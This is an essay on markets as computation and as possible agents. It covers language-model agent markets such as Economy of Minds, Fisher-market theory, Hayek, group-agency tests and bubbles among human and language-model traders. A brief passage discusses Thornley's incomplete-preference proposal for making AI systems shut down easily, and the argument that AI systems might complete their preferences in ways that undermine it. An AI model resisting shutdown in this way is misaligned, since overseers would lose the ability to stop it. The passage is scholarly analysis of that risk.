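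Prices in a wide market can spread backwards by simple multiplication. If an agent turns each tonne of ore into half a tonne of steel, and steel sells for £600 a tonne, another tonne of ore is worth £300 to it. The mine can then use this price to value its own supplies. Neural networks learn by a similar calculation, backpropagation, which works backwards from the final error to find how much each connection affected it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the two calculations match if each agent knows what it can produce and prices are stable enough to predict.

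They also prove that a deep market can perform the same computation as a standard kind of neural network. But in their proof, only agents whose settings already match the network's have money. The proof therefore shows that the right distribution of wealth exists, without showing that trading would produce it.

The proposal is purely theoretical, and its authors acknowledge several obstacles. Computing prices for many goods at once is difficult, and it is unclear how to divide ownership of a world that the agents can only partly observe. Blindly trying large numbers of simple agents is also much less efficient than backpropagation, which calculates the direction in which to adjust each connection. And the computer would have to store many more agents than it ends up using.

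A market of language models avoids part of this problem because its agents are capable from the start. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a deep market in which the state is a message and each winning agent adds a reasoning step to it.

### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market much like this. In each experiment, all the agents run on the same language model, which never changes. An agent consists of a prompt describing when to act, another describing what to do, a fixed bid and some money. The populations have been small, with 10 to 17 agents according to John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work.

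The agents work through a training task as follows:

1. Each agent reads the current state and decides whether to compete for the next step.
2. The highest bidder among those that want to act wins, with ties broken at random.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the first, and acts.
4. The auctions continue until the task ends, and the last agent to act receives the reward.

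If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores the other agents to their earlier state and runs the task again. All agents pay rent from time to time, which eventually bankrupts those that never do anything useful. New agents replace the bankrupt ones. Some are copies of the richest agent with slightly changed prompts, a method Qi and colleagues call exploitation. Others come from exploration, in which the language model rewrites the prompt of a failed or poor agent to correct its mistakes.

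John writes that agents estimate how well suited they are to a step and bid accordingly. In the system that Qi and colleagues tested, agents decide only whether to compete. A new agent receives a fixed bid slightly above the highest competing bid in the first auction it enters, so it is certain to win that auction.

Even so, bankruptcy and copying can push bids towards the right level. Suppose acting in a certain state brings in 8 on average, and the only agent that can do it bids 5. It earns 3 each time and grows rich, so the system copies it. The copy bids slightly more, perhaps 5.20, and so acts in place of the original. Later copies bid still more, until one bids above 8, loses money and goes bankrupt, which leaves the highest surviving bid just under 8.

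Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid will end up close to the true value if the same situation keeps recurring, its average payoff stays the same, and very good new agents always have a chance of appearing. The last condition assumes much of what the system is supposed to achieve. In practice, each agent has a single bid for all the situations in which it acts, so the bid can match only the average value of those situations.

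The researchers tried other rules, including bids chosen by the language model and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They note that Baum also found adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles.

During testing, all payments stop, and the auction only chooses the next agent. Wealth then has no influence, whereas in Carol and Dev's market it determined how much each belief counted. The surviving agents' prompts and bids store what the system has learned.

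### Best runs and average runs

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. For mathematics, they used competition problems from the MATH collection. Separate agents handled planning, execution and checking, and each could write only short outputs. For finance, each agent had only one of the four tools needed to research company filings. The other tasks were answering open-ended science questions, fitting neural-network calculations onto a computer chip, and writing a program to send data cheaply between cloud computing centres.

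The most prominent result is on MATH, where a population built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.9% before training and 57.0% after it in the best run. The mean after training was 43.9%, eight percentage points below the 51.9% for a single "complete" agent, which uses the same model but can write out a whole solution. The 51.9% is the model's officially reported score, not a result from the researchers' own test.

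| Task | Economy of Minds, mean | Economy of Minds, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one complete agent |
| Finance | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one complete agent |
| Science | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, complete agents that evolve without a market |
| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | Not reported | 43.1, one complete agent |
| Data transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, an evolutionary coding program |

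The finance result is better, since even the mean beats the complete agent. But the test had only 20 questions, so a difference of 7.5 points equals one and a half questions. The science test also had 20 questions, and its best score comes from choosing among several stages of training, which favours lucky results.

In chip design, the product of energy use and delay, where lower is better, was 9% lower for the market than for the complete agent and about half that of DOSA, a specialised method without language models. On the hardest calculations, the agents repeatedly found a layout that engineers know to be effective, without being told to look for it.

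For data transfer, the market needed 30 rounds, while the rival program used 300. Qi and colleagues call the figure of 673 an average in one place and the best result in another.

### How much is due to trade

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time in the finance task.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
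| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points. The untrained population had scored 45.0%, so removing failed agents and copying rich ones without repairing the failures seems to have been worse than no training. On MATH, changing the economic settings made little difference. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the mean by about two points, and changing the size of the rewards lowered it by three to five.

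These results suggest that evolutionary search, the repeated rewriting and selection of prompts, accounted for most of the system's performance. They are not conclusive, because payments also decide which agents become rich enough to be copied and which go bankrupt. Qi and colleagues do not explain what replaced the auctions in the test without them, or whether the agents still paid each other. A cleaner test would keep the rewriting but select agents by how many successful tasks they took part in. If the scores stayed the same, the payments would be adding little.

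In the science task, rewriting changed the instructions of an agent that did calculations from four general ones to eight that were more specific, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. The agent's descendants accounted for nine of the eleven successes in a training run of 40 tasks. The agent first learned these habits on physics problems, and later versions used them on questions in chemistry and biology.

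Qi and colleagues argue that such improvements also changed how the agents worked together. Early on, the market solved a physics problem in ten steps, including three separate checks. After the calculating agent learned to check its own work, the market solved a protein purification problem in three steps, although it had 14 agents to choose from. But an even earlier success also took three steps, and a later one took ten, so the trend is unclear.

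There is better evidence that the market can keep its agents specialised. When the researchers added a generalist, a finance agent with access to all four tools, it briefly multiplied and then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled up with advice for every kind of problem, but the specialists' prompts had become more exact about one kind.

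### Markets and central coordinators

The obvious alternative to a market is a coordinator that divides up the work and checks the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising language-model agents, including a single agent, a team with a coordinator and a "decentralised" team whose members debated until they agreed. All the systems had the same tools and matched computing budgets. A later version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. None of the teams used prices, so the study does not test markets, but its results provide a baseline that a market would have to beat.

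Agents can benefit greatly from working together without prices, at least on the finance benchmark that Qi and colleagues also used. The team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. Debating teams gained 74.5%. The average relative gain for Economy of Minds was about 17%, but the two studies' scores are not directly comparable because their models and test questions differed.

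Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. In a team of three, a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe and another check supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Nobody has tested an auction on PlanCraft, but it might prevent some of this waste, because an agent that adds nothing to a task cannot expect to resell the task at a profit.

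Coordinators have an advantage in catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately and by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. They based these estimates on the extra work recorded in the agents' logs. The share of tasks that failed differed much less, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent rate. A bucket brigade has no agent assigned to check the others' work, so mistakes go unnoticed unless a later agent recognises them and refuses to pay.

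A central system can also use an auction for one purpose. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, treat the opportunity to speak as a scarce resource. Their agents learn to bid for it based on how much useful information they expect a message to contain for its length, and a central auction decides who speaks. The system scored 84.32% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 91.21% on HumanEval, a programming test. On a set of school mathematics problems it used 6.25 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, which Fan and colleagues describe as a fraction of what leading methods use. Agents also learned to stay silent when they had little to add. Because the agents bid for a shared resource, this system is closer to Miller and Drexler's market for processor time than to Holland's bucket brigade.

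Economy of Minds is less decentralised than the comparison suggests. People chose the starting roles, and in the science task they barred agents with the same role from acting twice in a row. In the data-transfer task, only agents with a finishing role could bid near the end. Qi and colleagues argue that a coordinator's work grows in proportion to the number of agents. But the market's work does too, because every agent must decide at every step whether to act. A ten-step task with 14 agents can require 140 such decisions.

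The researchers did not test Economy of Minds against a central coordinator, or against alternatives using the same amount of computation. John reports that they plan to compare three ways of using a fixed amount of computation: training a stronger model, letting one model work longer on each problem, and dividing the work among more agents. The planned comparison does not include a central coordinator, although the argument for Economy of Minds is that it can do without one.

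## Whether a market has a goal of its own

Researchers who build a market inside a machine choose the reward it is meant to maximise, but nobody chooses one for an ordinary market. An ordinary market's outcome can still maximise a quantity that no trader is trying to maximise. This is the best reason to think that a market has a goal in more than the weak sense of returning to the same state after a disturbance. But the quantity changes whenever one trader grows richer relative to another, and by the main tests of agency, the traders usually count as agents and the market does not.

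### A quantity that no trader is maximising

Suppose Erin and Farid are the only buyers in a market with one unit of bread and one unit of wine for sale. Each brings a fixed sum of money that has no other use, which makes this what economists call a Fisher market. Erin always spends 75% of her money on bread and 25% on wine, and Farid does the reverse. Someone with Erin's habits is maximising

u = bread^0.75 × wine^0.25,

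which can serve as a measure of her satisfaction.

If Erin and Farid each have £1, they spend £0.75 + £0.25 = £1 on bread and the same on wine, so each good costs £1. If Erin has £2 and Farid still has £1, they spend £1.50 + £0.25 = £1.75 on bread and £0.50 + £0.75 = £1.25 on wine.

| | Erin has £1, Farid has £1 | Erin has £2, Farid has £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of bread | £1 | £1.75 |
| Price of wine | £1 | £1.25 |
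| Erin gets | 0.75 bread, 0.25 wine | 0.86 bread, 0.40 wine |
| Farid gets | 0.25 bread, 0.75 wine | 0.14 bread, 0.60 wine |
| The outcome maximises | ln u(Erin) + ln u(Farid) | 2 ln u(Erin) + ln u(Farid) |

The last row follows from a result of Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, which *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) dates to 1959. They showed that the equilibrium of a Fisher market divides the goods so as to maximise

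Σ Bᵢ ln uᵢ,

where Bᵢ is buyer i's budget and uᵢ is that buyer's satisfaction. *Matching Markets* (2021) gives the theorem for buyers who gain the same satisfaction from every extra unit of a good, and adds that the equilibrium prices are unique. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) proves a version for a wider class of tastes.

When Erin and Farid each have £1, the part of the sum that depends on bread is 0.75 ln b + 0.25 ln(1 − b), where b is Erin's share of the bread. It is largest when its derivative is zero, so 0.75/b = 0.25/(1 − b). This gives b = 0.75, the share she buys. Both sides of the equation then equal 1, the price of bread. *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016) explains that, in general, maximising the sum also gives the price of each good. The price measures how fast the sum would grow if there were more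 of that good.

Takashi Negishi applied a similar idea to economies in which people sell goods they own instead of arriving with fixed budgets. Under standard assumptions, an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the utility they get from an extra pound. A rich person gets less utility from an extra pound than a poor person with the same tastes, so the rich person's weight is larger. If Erin's utility is ln u and her budget is B, an extra pound gives her 1/B in utility, so her weight is B, as in the Fisher market.

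Neither Erin nor Farid cares about this sum or could calculate it from what they know. Trading still maximizes it, and if their tastes changed, the same trading rules would lead to a new maximum.

But a weighted sum of this kind is easy to find once the outcome is known. Jackson and Yariv (2018) note in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that when people value each extra unit less than the last, every Pareto-efficient division of goods maximises a weighted sum of utilities for some set of weights. If a government rationed bread and wine efficiently, the result would maximise such a sum too. So the existence of the sum shows only that the outcome is efficient. To count as a goal, the sum would have to keep the same weights when circumstances change, but the table shows that Erin's extra pound doubled her weight in the sum although nobody's tastes had changed.

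The distribution of money could be regarded as the market's stored goal, but it also determines how much each person's beliefs count, as it did in the betting market between Carol and Dev. Moving money from one buyer to another changes what the market does without changing anyone's tastes, as an edit to a stored goal would be expected to. But if Carol wins a bet about the weather and also likes bread, her forecasts and her appetite will both count for more from then on. The market will supply more bread to her, even though the bet showed nothing about how much bread people should have. An agent whose goal was separate from its beliefs could learn about the weather without changing what it wants.

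### Whether one imagined shopper could stand in for everyone

If a market had a stable goal, its choices should look like those of a single person. Economists often make a similar assumption when they model a whole economy as one "representative agent", an imagined decision-maker whose choices match everyone's combined choices, but several theorems show that this assumption is rarely justified.

William Gorman asked in 1953 when the total amount that people buy depends only on prices and their total income, not on how that income is divided. For this to hold, everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way at any given prices, whether they are rich or poor. Erin and Farid don't meet this condition, because she would spend 75p of an extra pound on bread and he would spend 25p. If both goods cost £1 and the two of them have £3 in total, they want 1.75 units of bread when Erin has £2 of it,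 but 1.25 units when Farid does. A single shopper with £3 and fixed tastes would not change how much bread they wanted while prices stayed the same.

A market can still behave as though it had one goal if the distribution of wealth stays fixed. For example, if Erin always has twice as much money as Farid, a single shopper with their combined money who spends seven-twelfths of it on bread would buy exactly what the two of them buy, at any prices.

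Prices tend to change that distribution, because a rise in the price of bread makes bakers richer. This is one reason for the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, which the three economists published in separate papers in 1973 and 1974. Jackson and Yariv summarise it as showing that even if every individual's demand is well behaved, total demand may not be. In particular, it may violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, a basic rule of consistent choice. Under this rule, someone who picks one basket of goods when they could have afforded another should not later pick the other when they could still afford the first.

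Scarf's economy, in which three people each own one good and want two, breaks this rule. When all three prices are 1, together they want one unit of each good, which costs 3. When A costs 2 and the others still cost 1, they want 1 unit of A, 7/6 of B and 5/6 of C, which costs 4, the same as one unit of each. The second basket also costs 3 at the original prices, so the group can afford both baskets in both situations, yet it chooses a different one each time. Each person's tastes are consistent throughout, but the price change shifts wealth among them.

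Jackson and Yariv prove a result of their own. They consider families of utility functions V(x; a), where x is what someone receives and a is a personal trait such as dislike of risk. They ask whether a group of people from such a family could have a representative from the same family, so that

V(Σ λᵢxᵢ; ā) = Σ λᵢV(xᵢ; aᵢ)

for some weights λᵢ and some trait ā. When each person has their own share of the goods, this works only if satisfaction rises in a straight line with the amount received, so that a tenth loaf is worth as much as the first. It must also rise equally fast for everyone. Economists almost never assume such tastes.

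Even when people share a single reward, the representative can have a trait that none of them has. Suppose two people differ only in their relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of risk. One person's is 0.25 and the other's is 0.75, whatever the size of the reward. The pair's combined risk aversion still falls as the reward grows. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, with equal weights, it is 0.65 when the reward is a sixteenth, 0.5 when the reward is 1, and 0.35 when the reward is 16.

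This theorem is less damaging to the idea of a market goal than its title suggests, because Jackson and Yariv require the representative to be the same kind of chooser as the people represented. The pair in the last example still has a consistent goal, since it always maximises the same sum. A group might also have consistent preferences about who gets what, even if it has none about totals. The results of Gorman, Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu are a more serious problem because they apply to any fixed goal over the totals, whatever its form.

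### Whether traders would agree on a goal

AI alignment researchers have debated whether traders would tolerate this inconsistency. The debate grew out of John Wentworth's question about what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. A trader with circular preferences, who would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, loses money each time they complete the cycle. Markets are hard to exploit like this, and some arguments suggest that anything unexploitable must be maximising a utility function.

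At first he concluded that markets don't have goals of their own. Suppose an outsider offers Erin and Farid a little bread in exchange for the same amount of wine. If Erin has £2 and Farid has £1, bread is more expensive than wine, so one of them will accept. If Farid has the £2, neither will accept, but they would make the opposite trade. The pair's choices therefore depend on who has the money, which an outsider may not see. The outsider still can't exploit them by trading back and forth, because money moves from Erin to Farid only if she agrees to it. Theorists call such a pair's preferences incomplete, because the pair has no preference between some situations and stays in whichever one it is in.

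Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that this was a mistake because it ignored contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell explain the argument with an example in which two people, John and David, have to share a pizza. Someone occasionally offers them a different topping, and either can veto the change.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
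| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John refuses to switch to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David refuses to switch to pepperoni. No utility function fits this behaviour. If "no preference" meant that two toppings were equally good, mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni, so mushroom would be as good as pepperoni.

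They could both do better by each giving up one veto. John would allow a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would allow a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose this makes them 10 percentage points less likely to end up with mushroom and 10 points more likely to end up with pepperoni, while the chance of anchovy stays the same. Each of them then gains 0.1 on average. But if offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy, David would lose from the deal, because he would give up too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making each veto lapse at random, with probabilities that keep the chance of anchovy unchanged.

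After the contract, John and David act as though they ranked pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this is typical. Whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, its members can gain by agreeing on a ranking, so they will keep making contracts until the group has a utility function.

Erin and Farid could do something similar with insurance. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of them gets £2 and which gets £1. If they agree beforehand to share the £3 equally, each has an expected ln u of −0.56, compared with −0.61 without the deal. The contract also fixes their weights, which gives the market a stable goal, because it will maximise the same sum however the coin lands.

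This works only because they agree about the coin. If each were confident of winning, they might prefer to bet on it, as Carol and Dev did, and the winner's weight would grow. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes shared beliefs about future offers, and suggest that bets or insurance might repair the argument when beliefs differ. They describe it as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof, and mention that bargaining could break down.

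They challenge economists by arguing, roughly, that anyone who thinks markets have no representative agent should be able to get rich. If traders are missing out on gains from contracts, somebody could arrange the contracts and keep a share of the gains. The insurance industry shows that this is sometimes true. But contracts cost money to design, sell and enforce, so gains too small to cover those costs will go uncollected, and nobody can insure against being born poor. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect markets to become somewhat more like a single agent as contracting gets cheaper, but it doesn't show that any existing market already behaves like one.

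The dispute matters to alignment researchers because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. If such systems tend to complete their own preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell argue, the proposal needs a way to prevent this. The argument about markets does not automatically apply to AI systems, because traders usually look ahead when they sign a contract, whereas the systems in Wentworth and Lorell's simple model ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that it is odd for such systems to plan ahead only when they make contracts, but they point out that a designer or an evolutionary process could take the place of that planning.

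### Hayek's distinction between an economy and a market

In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, Hayek (1968) attributes the search for a market's goal to people using the word "economy" for two different things. A household, a business or a government is an economy in the original sense, because someone arranges its resources to serve a single ranking of ends. A market connects many such economies, each with its own ranking. Hayek proposed calling the market a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that means to exchange, but also to admit into a community and to turn from an enemy into a friend.

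Hayek wrote that a catallaxy, his term for the order a market produces, "neither ought nor can be made to serve a particular hierarchy of concrete ends". Even an economist studying a market does not know all the ends that people in it pursue, so he thought it meaningless to judge a market by how well it achieves them. He also withdrew his support for a famous definition of economics as the study of how to use scarce means for given ends, because nobody in a market is given all the ends.

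Part of Hayek's argument is true only by definition. He said that a spontaneous order has no purpose because nobody deliberately made it, but nobody deliberately made human beings either, and they have purposes. Also, just because nobody knows a goal doesn't mean that nothing is pursuing it. Erin and Farid's market maximises its weighted sum whether or not anyone has written that sum down.

Hayek went on to describe something that sounds like a goal. He wrote that competition "aims at" a more modest result, in which people produce whatever they make at the lowest possible cost. He accepted that luck would influence how much each person gets, because he thought this made the total as large as possible. A market could meet this standard of efficiency with any distribution of wealth. The standard does not rank bread for Erin against wine for Farid, as a household's ranking of ends would have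 to.

The mathematics supports him on this central point. The market weighs Erin's wants against Farid's only by how much money each has, so the weights change when their money does. This differs from a family that decides medicine comes before wine and keeps to that decision when one of its members gets a pay rise.

### Markets under price controls

Some people see signs of a goal in what happens when a government tries to suppress a market. If it caps prices, goods become scarce and buyers queue, accept poorer quality or offer bribes in place of a higher price. If it bans trade with another country, goods arrive through a third. The market seems to restore what the government took away, as an animal might find its way round an obstacle.

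In the double-auction example, buyers value the good at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. Two units are sold at a price between 6 and 7, for a total gain of 10. If a government caps the price at 4, only Seller 3 is still willing to sell, and several buyers queue for the unit. Buyer 8 will wait until he has given up time worth 4 to him, because that time and the price of 4 together equal the 8 he thinks the good is worth. Buyer 10 is willing to wait longer, so she gets the good after giving up time worth about 4 to her and paying the seller 4.

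The queue allocated the good to the buyer who valued it most, as the missing price would have, but it restored nothing else. One unit changes hands instead of two. Buyer 10 gives up about 8 for her unit, counting the wait, which is more than any equilibrium price. The total gain is 7 minus the 4 lost in waiting, or 3 instead of 10. If Buyer 8 and Seller 5 can trade illegally at 6.50, they recover another 3. How much of the original result returns depends on how easily people can evade the cap.

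A market that was trying to maximise the total gain would not waste 4 on waiting. It could save nearly all of that if Buyer 10 paid both Buyer 8 and Buyer 6 to stay at home. Each buyer queues because that is their best choice while the others are queueing. The overall pattern looks purposeful because many people have similar reasons for evading the same rule. A return to the old price once the cap is lifted is the weak kind of goal that Smith had already described for black cloth.

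### The Market Mind Hypothesis

A much bolder view is that a market is literally a mind. *Minds and markets as complex systems* (Johnson, Schotanus and Kelso, 2024) reviews a theory called the Market Mind Hypothesis, which holds that economic activity forms a collective mind and that market-like forces operate inside individual minds. The theory builds on the idea of the extended mind, in which thinking can take place partly outside the head, as when someone relies on a notebook to remember things. On this view, a market extends the minds of its investors. Defenders of the theory add that the market has consciousness, which is spread among many people just as its information is.

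Johnson and colleagues compare minds and markets feature by feature, but their comparison does not include goals. Both have specialised parts, such as brain regions and firms, and neither has a central controller. Both also adapt through feedback and anticipate the future. The brain anticipates by correcting errors in its predictions, and financial markets do so through futures contracts, which fix a price today for later delivery.

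The similarities are real, but the features come from a general list for complex adaptive systems, and Johnson and colleagues mention that people also count immune systems, ant colonies and ecosystems among these. If sharing the features showed that a market is a mind, it would show the same of a forest. The list includes consciousness as an emergent property of minds, while the emergent properties it gives for markets are things like efficient allocation, crashes and market mood.

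The hypothesis relies on a set of mathematical models called Coordination Dynamics to study how individual minds coordinate. These models first described how people move their two hands in rhythm, and later versions covered ballet and brain activity. They may also help explain why markets switch suddenly between boom and bust. But Johnson and colleagues illustrate the same kind of switch with an audience whose clapping falls into time without anyone intending it. The fact that such a model fits a group therefore does not show that the group is conscious.

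Laboratory experiments have shown that markets can reflect some kinds of knowledge that no trader has. This is the best-supported part of the hypothesis. There is no comparable evidence that shared knowledge leads to shared consciousness, and even a conscious market would not necessarily have a goal.

### What a group needs in order to be an agent

Philosophers who think groups can be agents do not usually include markets. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments and churches can all be agents. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require an agent to have states that represent how things are, like beliefs, and states that motivate it, like desires. It must also be able to process both and act on them.

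Pettit illustrates goal-directed behaviour with a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It has to register each bottle's position and size, then adjust its movements until the bottle stands. A company can pursue a goal in a similar way. Its accounts record its position, its board sets a target, and its managers change what they do when the accounts fall short of it. The board can also change the target without changing the accounts.

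Prices come close to meeting the first condition, since people rely on the price in a prediction market as they might on a forecast.

The second condition is harder for a market to meet. Hayek admired the price system because tin users do not need to know whether the price rose because tin became scarcer or because people want more of it. But this means the price combines a fact about the world, how scarce tin is, with a desire, how much people want it. No separate part of the market plays the role of the board's target. The closest candidate is the distribution of wealth, which also mixes beliefs with desires.

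As for the third condition, individual people and companies do the processing and acting in a market. When a price cap creates a queue, each buyer notices the shortage, wants the good and decides how long to wait. The queue itself does not represent Buyer 10 getting the good as an outcome to bring about. Similarly, the Market Mind Hypothesis describes how traders' beliefs and moods influence each other, but it does not identify a state that sets a goal for the market as a whole.

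By these conditions, Hayek was right to separate markets from organisations, although List and Pettit reached their list of group agents by different reasoning. Companies and governments are organisations in Hayek's sense and agents in List and Pettit's.

### A causal test

List and Pettit's conditions require someone to look inside a system and decide what counts as a belief or a desire. Another approach is to run an experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world. A company that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

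The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it tries to go right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will go left once it has had a chance to learn this. It will also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the other way.

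To separate what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it, the experimenter next makes the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse goes. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

We can apply the same procedure to Erin and Farid, at least as a thought experiment. If bread starts to disagree with Erin, she buys less of it. If it starts to disagree with Farid, he buys less, and her purchases change only because the price does. Each person's decisions therefore respond to that person's own satisfaction. But if an economist doubles the weight on Farid's satisfaction in the sum that the market maximises, and leaves everyone's money where it is, nobody buys anything different. Giving Farid more money changes both what people buy and the sum that describes the outcome, but the sum itself causes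 nothing. The procedure therefore finds two agents, Erin and Farid, each with their own goal.

The market might still count as one agent in a less detailed description. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose. When they model the two parts separately, they find two agents with different goals, neither of which is simply to obtain the reward. When they leave out the internal details, they find one agent that seeks the reward. They consider both descriptions accurate and conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. A defender of market agency could therefore leave out Erin and Farid and describe only the total goods and the outcome. But the actor and critic serve a reward that stays the same when the details are left out.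 The less detailed description of the market fails when Erin and Farid's relative wealth changes, because the same goods then lead to a different outcome and nothing in the description explains why.

When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the algorithm counts them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. It would presumably also merge John and David if they signed the kind of contract Wentworth and Lorell describe, giving them a common goal for pizza. That would less clearly be an error, since the contract was supposed to create a shared goal.

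Kenton and colleagues also show that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on at the wrong times, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooling device, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

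Markets inside machines fit this pattern. When Chang's team moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one, their market of ready-made skills learned to head for the blue one, so it behaved as the definition requires while it was still learning. In Economy of Minds, by contrast, payments stop and bids stay fixed once training ends. If the reward changed after that, the auction would not respond until someone restarted training.

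## When the collective result serves none of its members

Whether or not a market has a goal, trading can settle into a result that nobody wants, or one that benefits some traders by harming others. Traders who learn from prices can reinforce one another's mistakes. Sellers can also learn from their profits not to compete. Even a market that works exactly as the theory predicts does not respond to the needs of people who have no money to spend.

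### Bubbles in the laboratory

In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published experiments in which people paid far too much for shares whose value they could work out. The participants traded for a fixed number of periods, typically 15, and each share paid a random dividend, with odds known to everyone, at the end of every period. With 15 periods and an average dividend of 24 cents, a share is worth $3.60 at the start, $3.36 after the first dividend and only 24 cents before the last. Prices in such markets often rise well above this shrinking value and then crash.

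Traders in these markets have no private information for the price to combine. The dividends are the same whatever people pay for the shares, so a trader who sells near the peak gains only what later buyers lose. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers on this design, which it describes as the most commonly used in experiments on asset markets.

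Smith and his colleagues found that when bids outnumbered offers in one period, the price tended to rise in the next. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found the same pattern among language-model traders. They describe a loop that could produce it. Traders see the price rise, expect it to keep rising and place more buy orders. Those orders push the price up again, which seems to confirm the forecast.

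### Language models that ride bubbles

Early tests suggested that language models would avoid this trap. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), traders could hold cash that earned 5% interest per period or a share that paid 0.7 per period on average. The share was always worth 14, because 14 in cash would also earn 0.7. In nineteen markets with human traders, the average price typically differed from this value by about 21. The typical gap was about 5 in markets of GPT-3.5 copies and less than 1 in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies. However, one of three markets that mixed six models produced a noticeable bubble.

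Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where traders submit forecasts instead of orders. Six traders forecast the price of a share over 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest on cash, so the share is worth 60. If all six traders always forecast 60, the price is exactly 60. But if they all forecast 80, the price is 79.05, so their forecasts are almost right, even though the share is badly overpriced.

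The payments reward traders for predicting one another, whatever the share is worth. Each trader earns up to 1,300 points per period, depending on how close their forecast is to the price. When all six steadily forecast 80, each earns 1,276. If one switches to the share's true value of 60, the price falls only to 75.87. That trader misses by almost 16 and earns nothing, while the other five still earn about 848 each.

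Forecasts of 80 would slowly sink towards 60, because each price falls slightly short of the forecast. A bubble needs traders who expect recent rises to continue, and people did so in five of the six markets in the original human experiment. Five of the 15 language models also produced bubbles, four of them every time. Three models stayed at or very near 60, and the other seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. More reasoning did not always help, as Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and stopped when the researchers turned it off.

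Saxena and colleagues then had six different models trade in the same market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. About half of the 50 mixed runs produced a bubble, and some of these bubbles began only after a long calm period. The models that had forecast 60 when trading with their own copies abandoned that forecast when it stopped earning rewards.

The researchers examined this change by placing one Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first forecast 60, then started predicting what the others would forecast. It made the price swings larger and averaged 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen traders. All six would have earned 1,300 per period by forecasting 60 throughout, so the bubble reduced every trader's earnings, including Gemini's.

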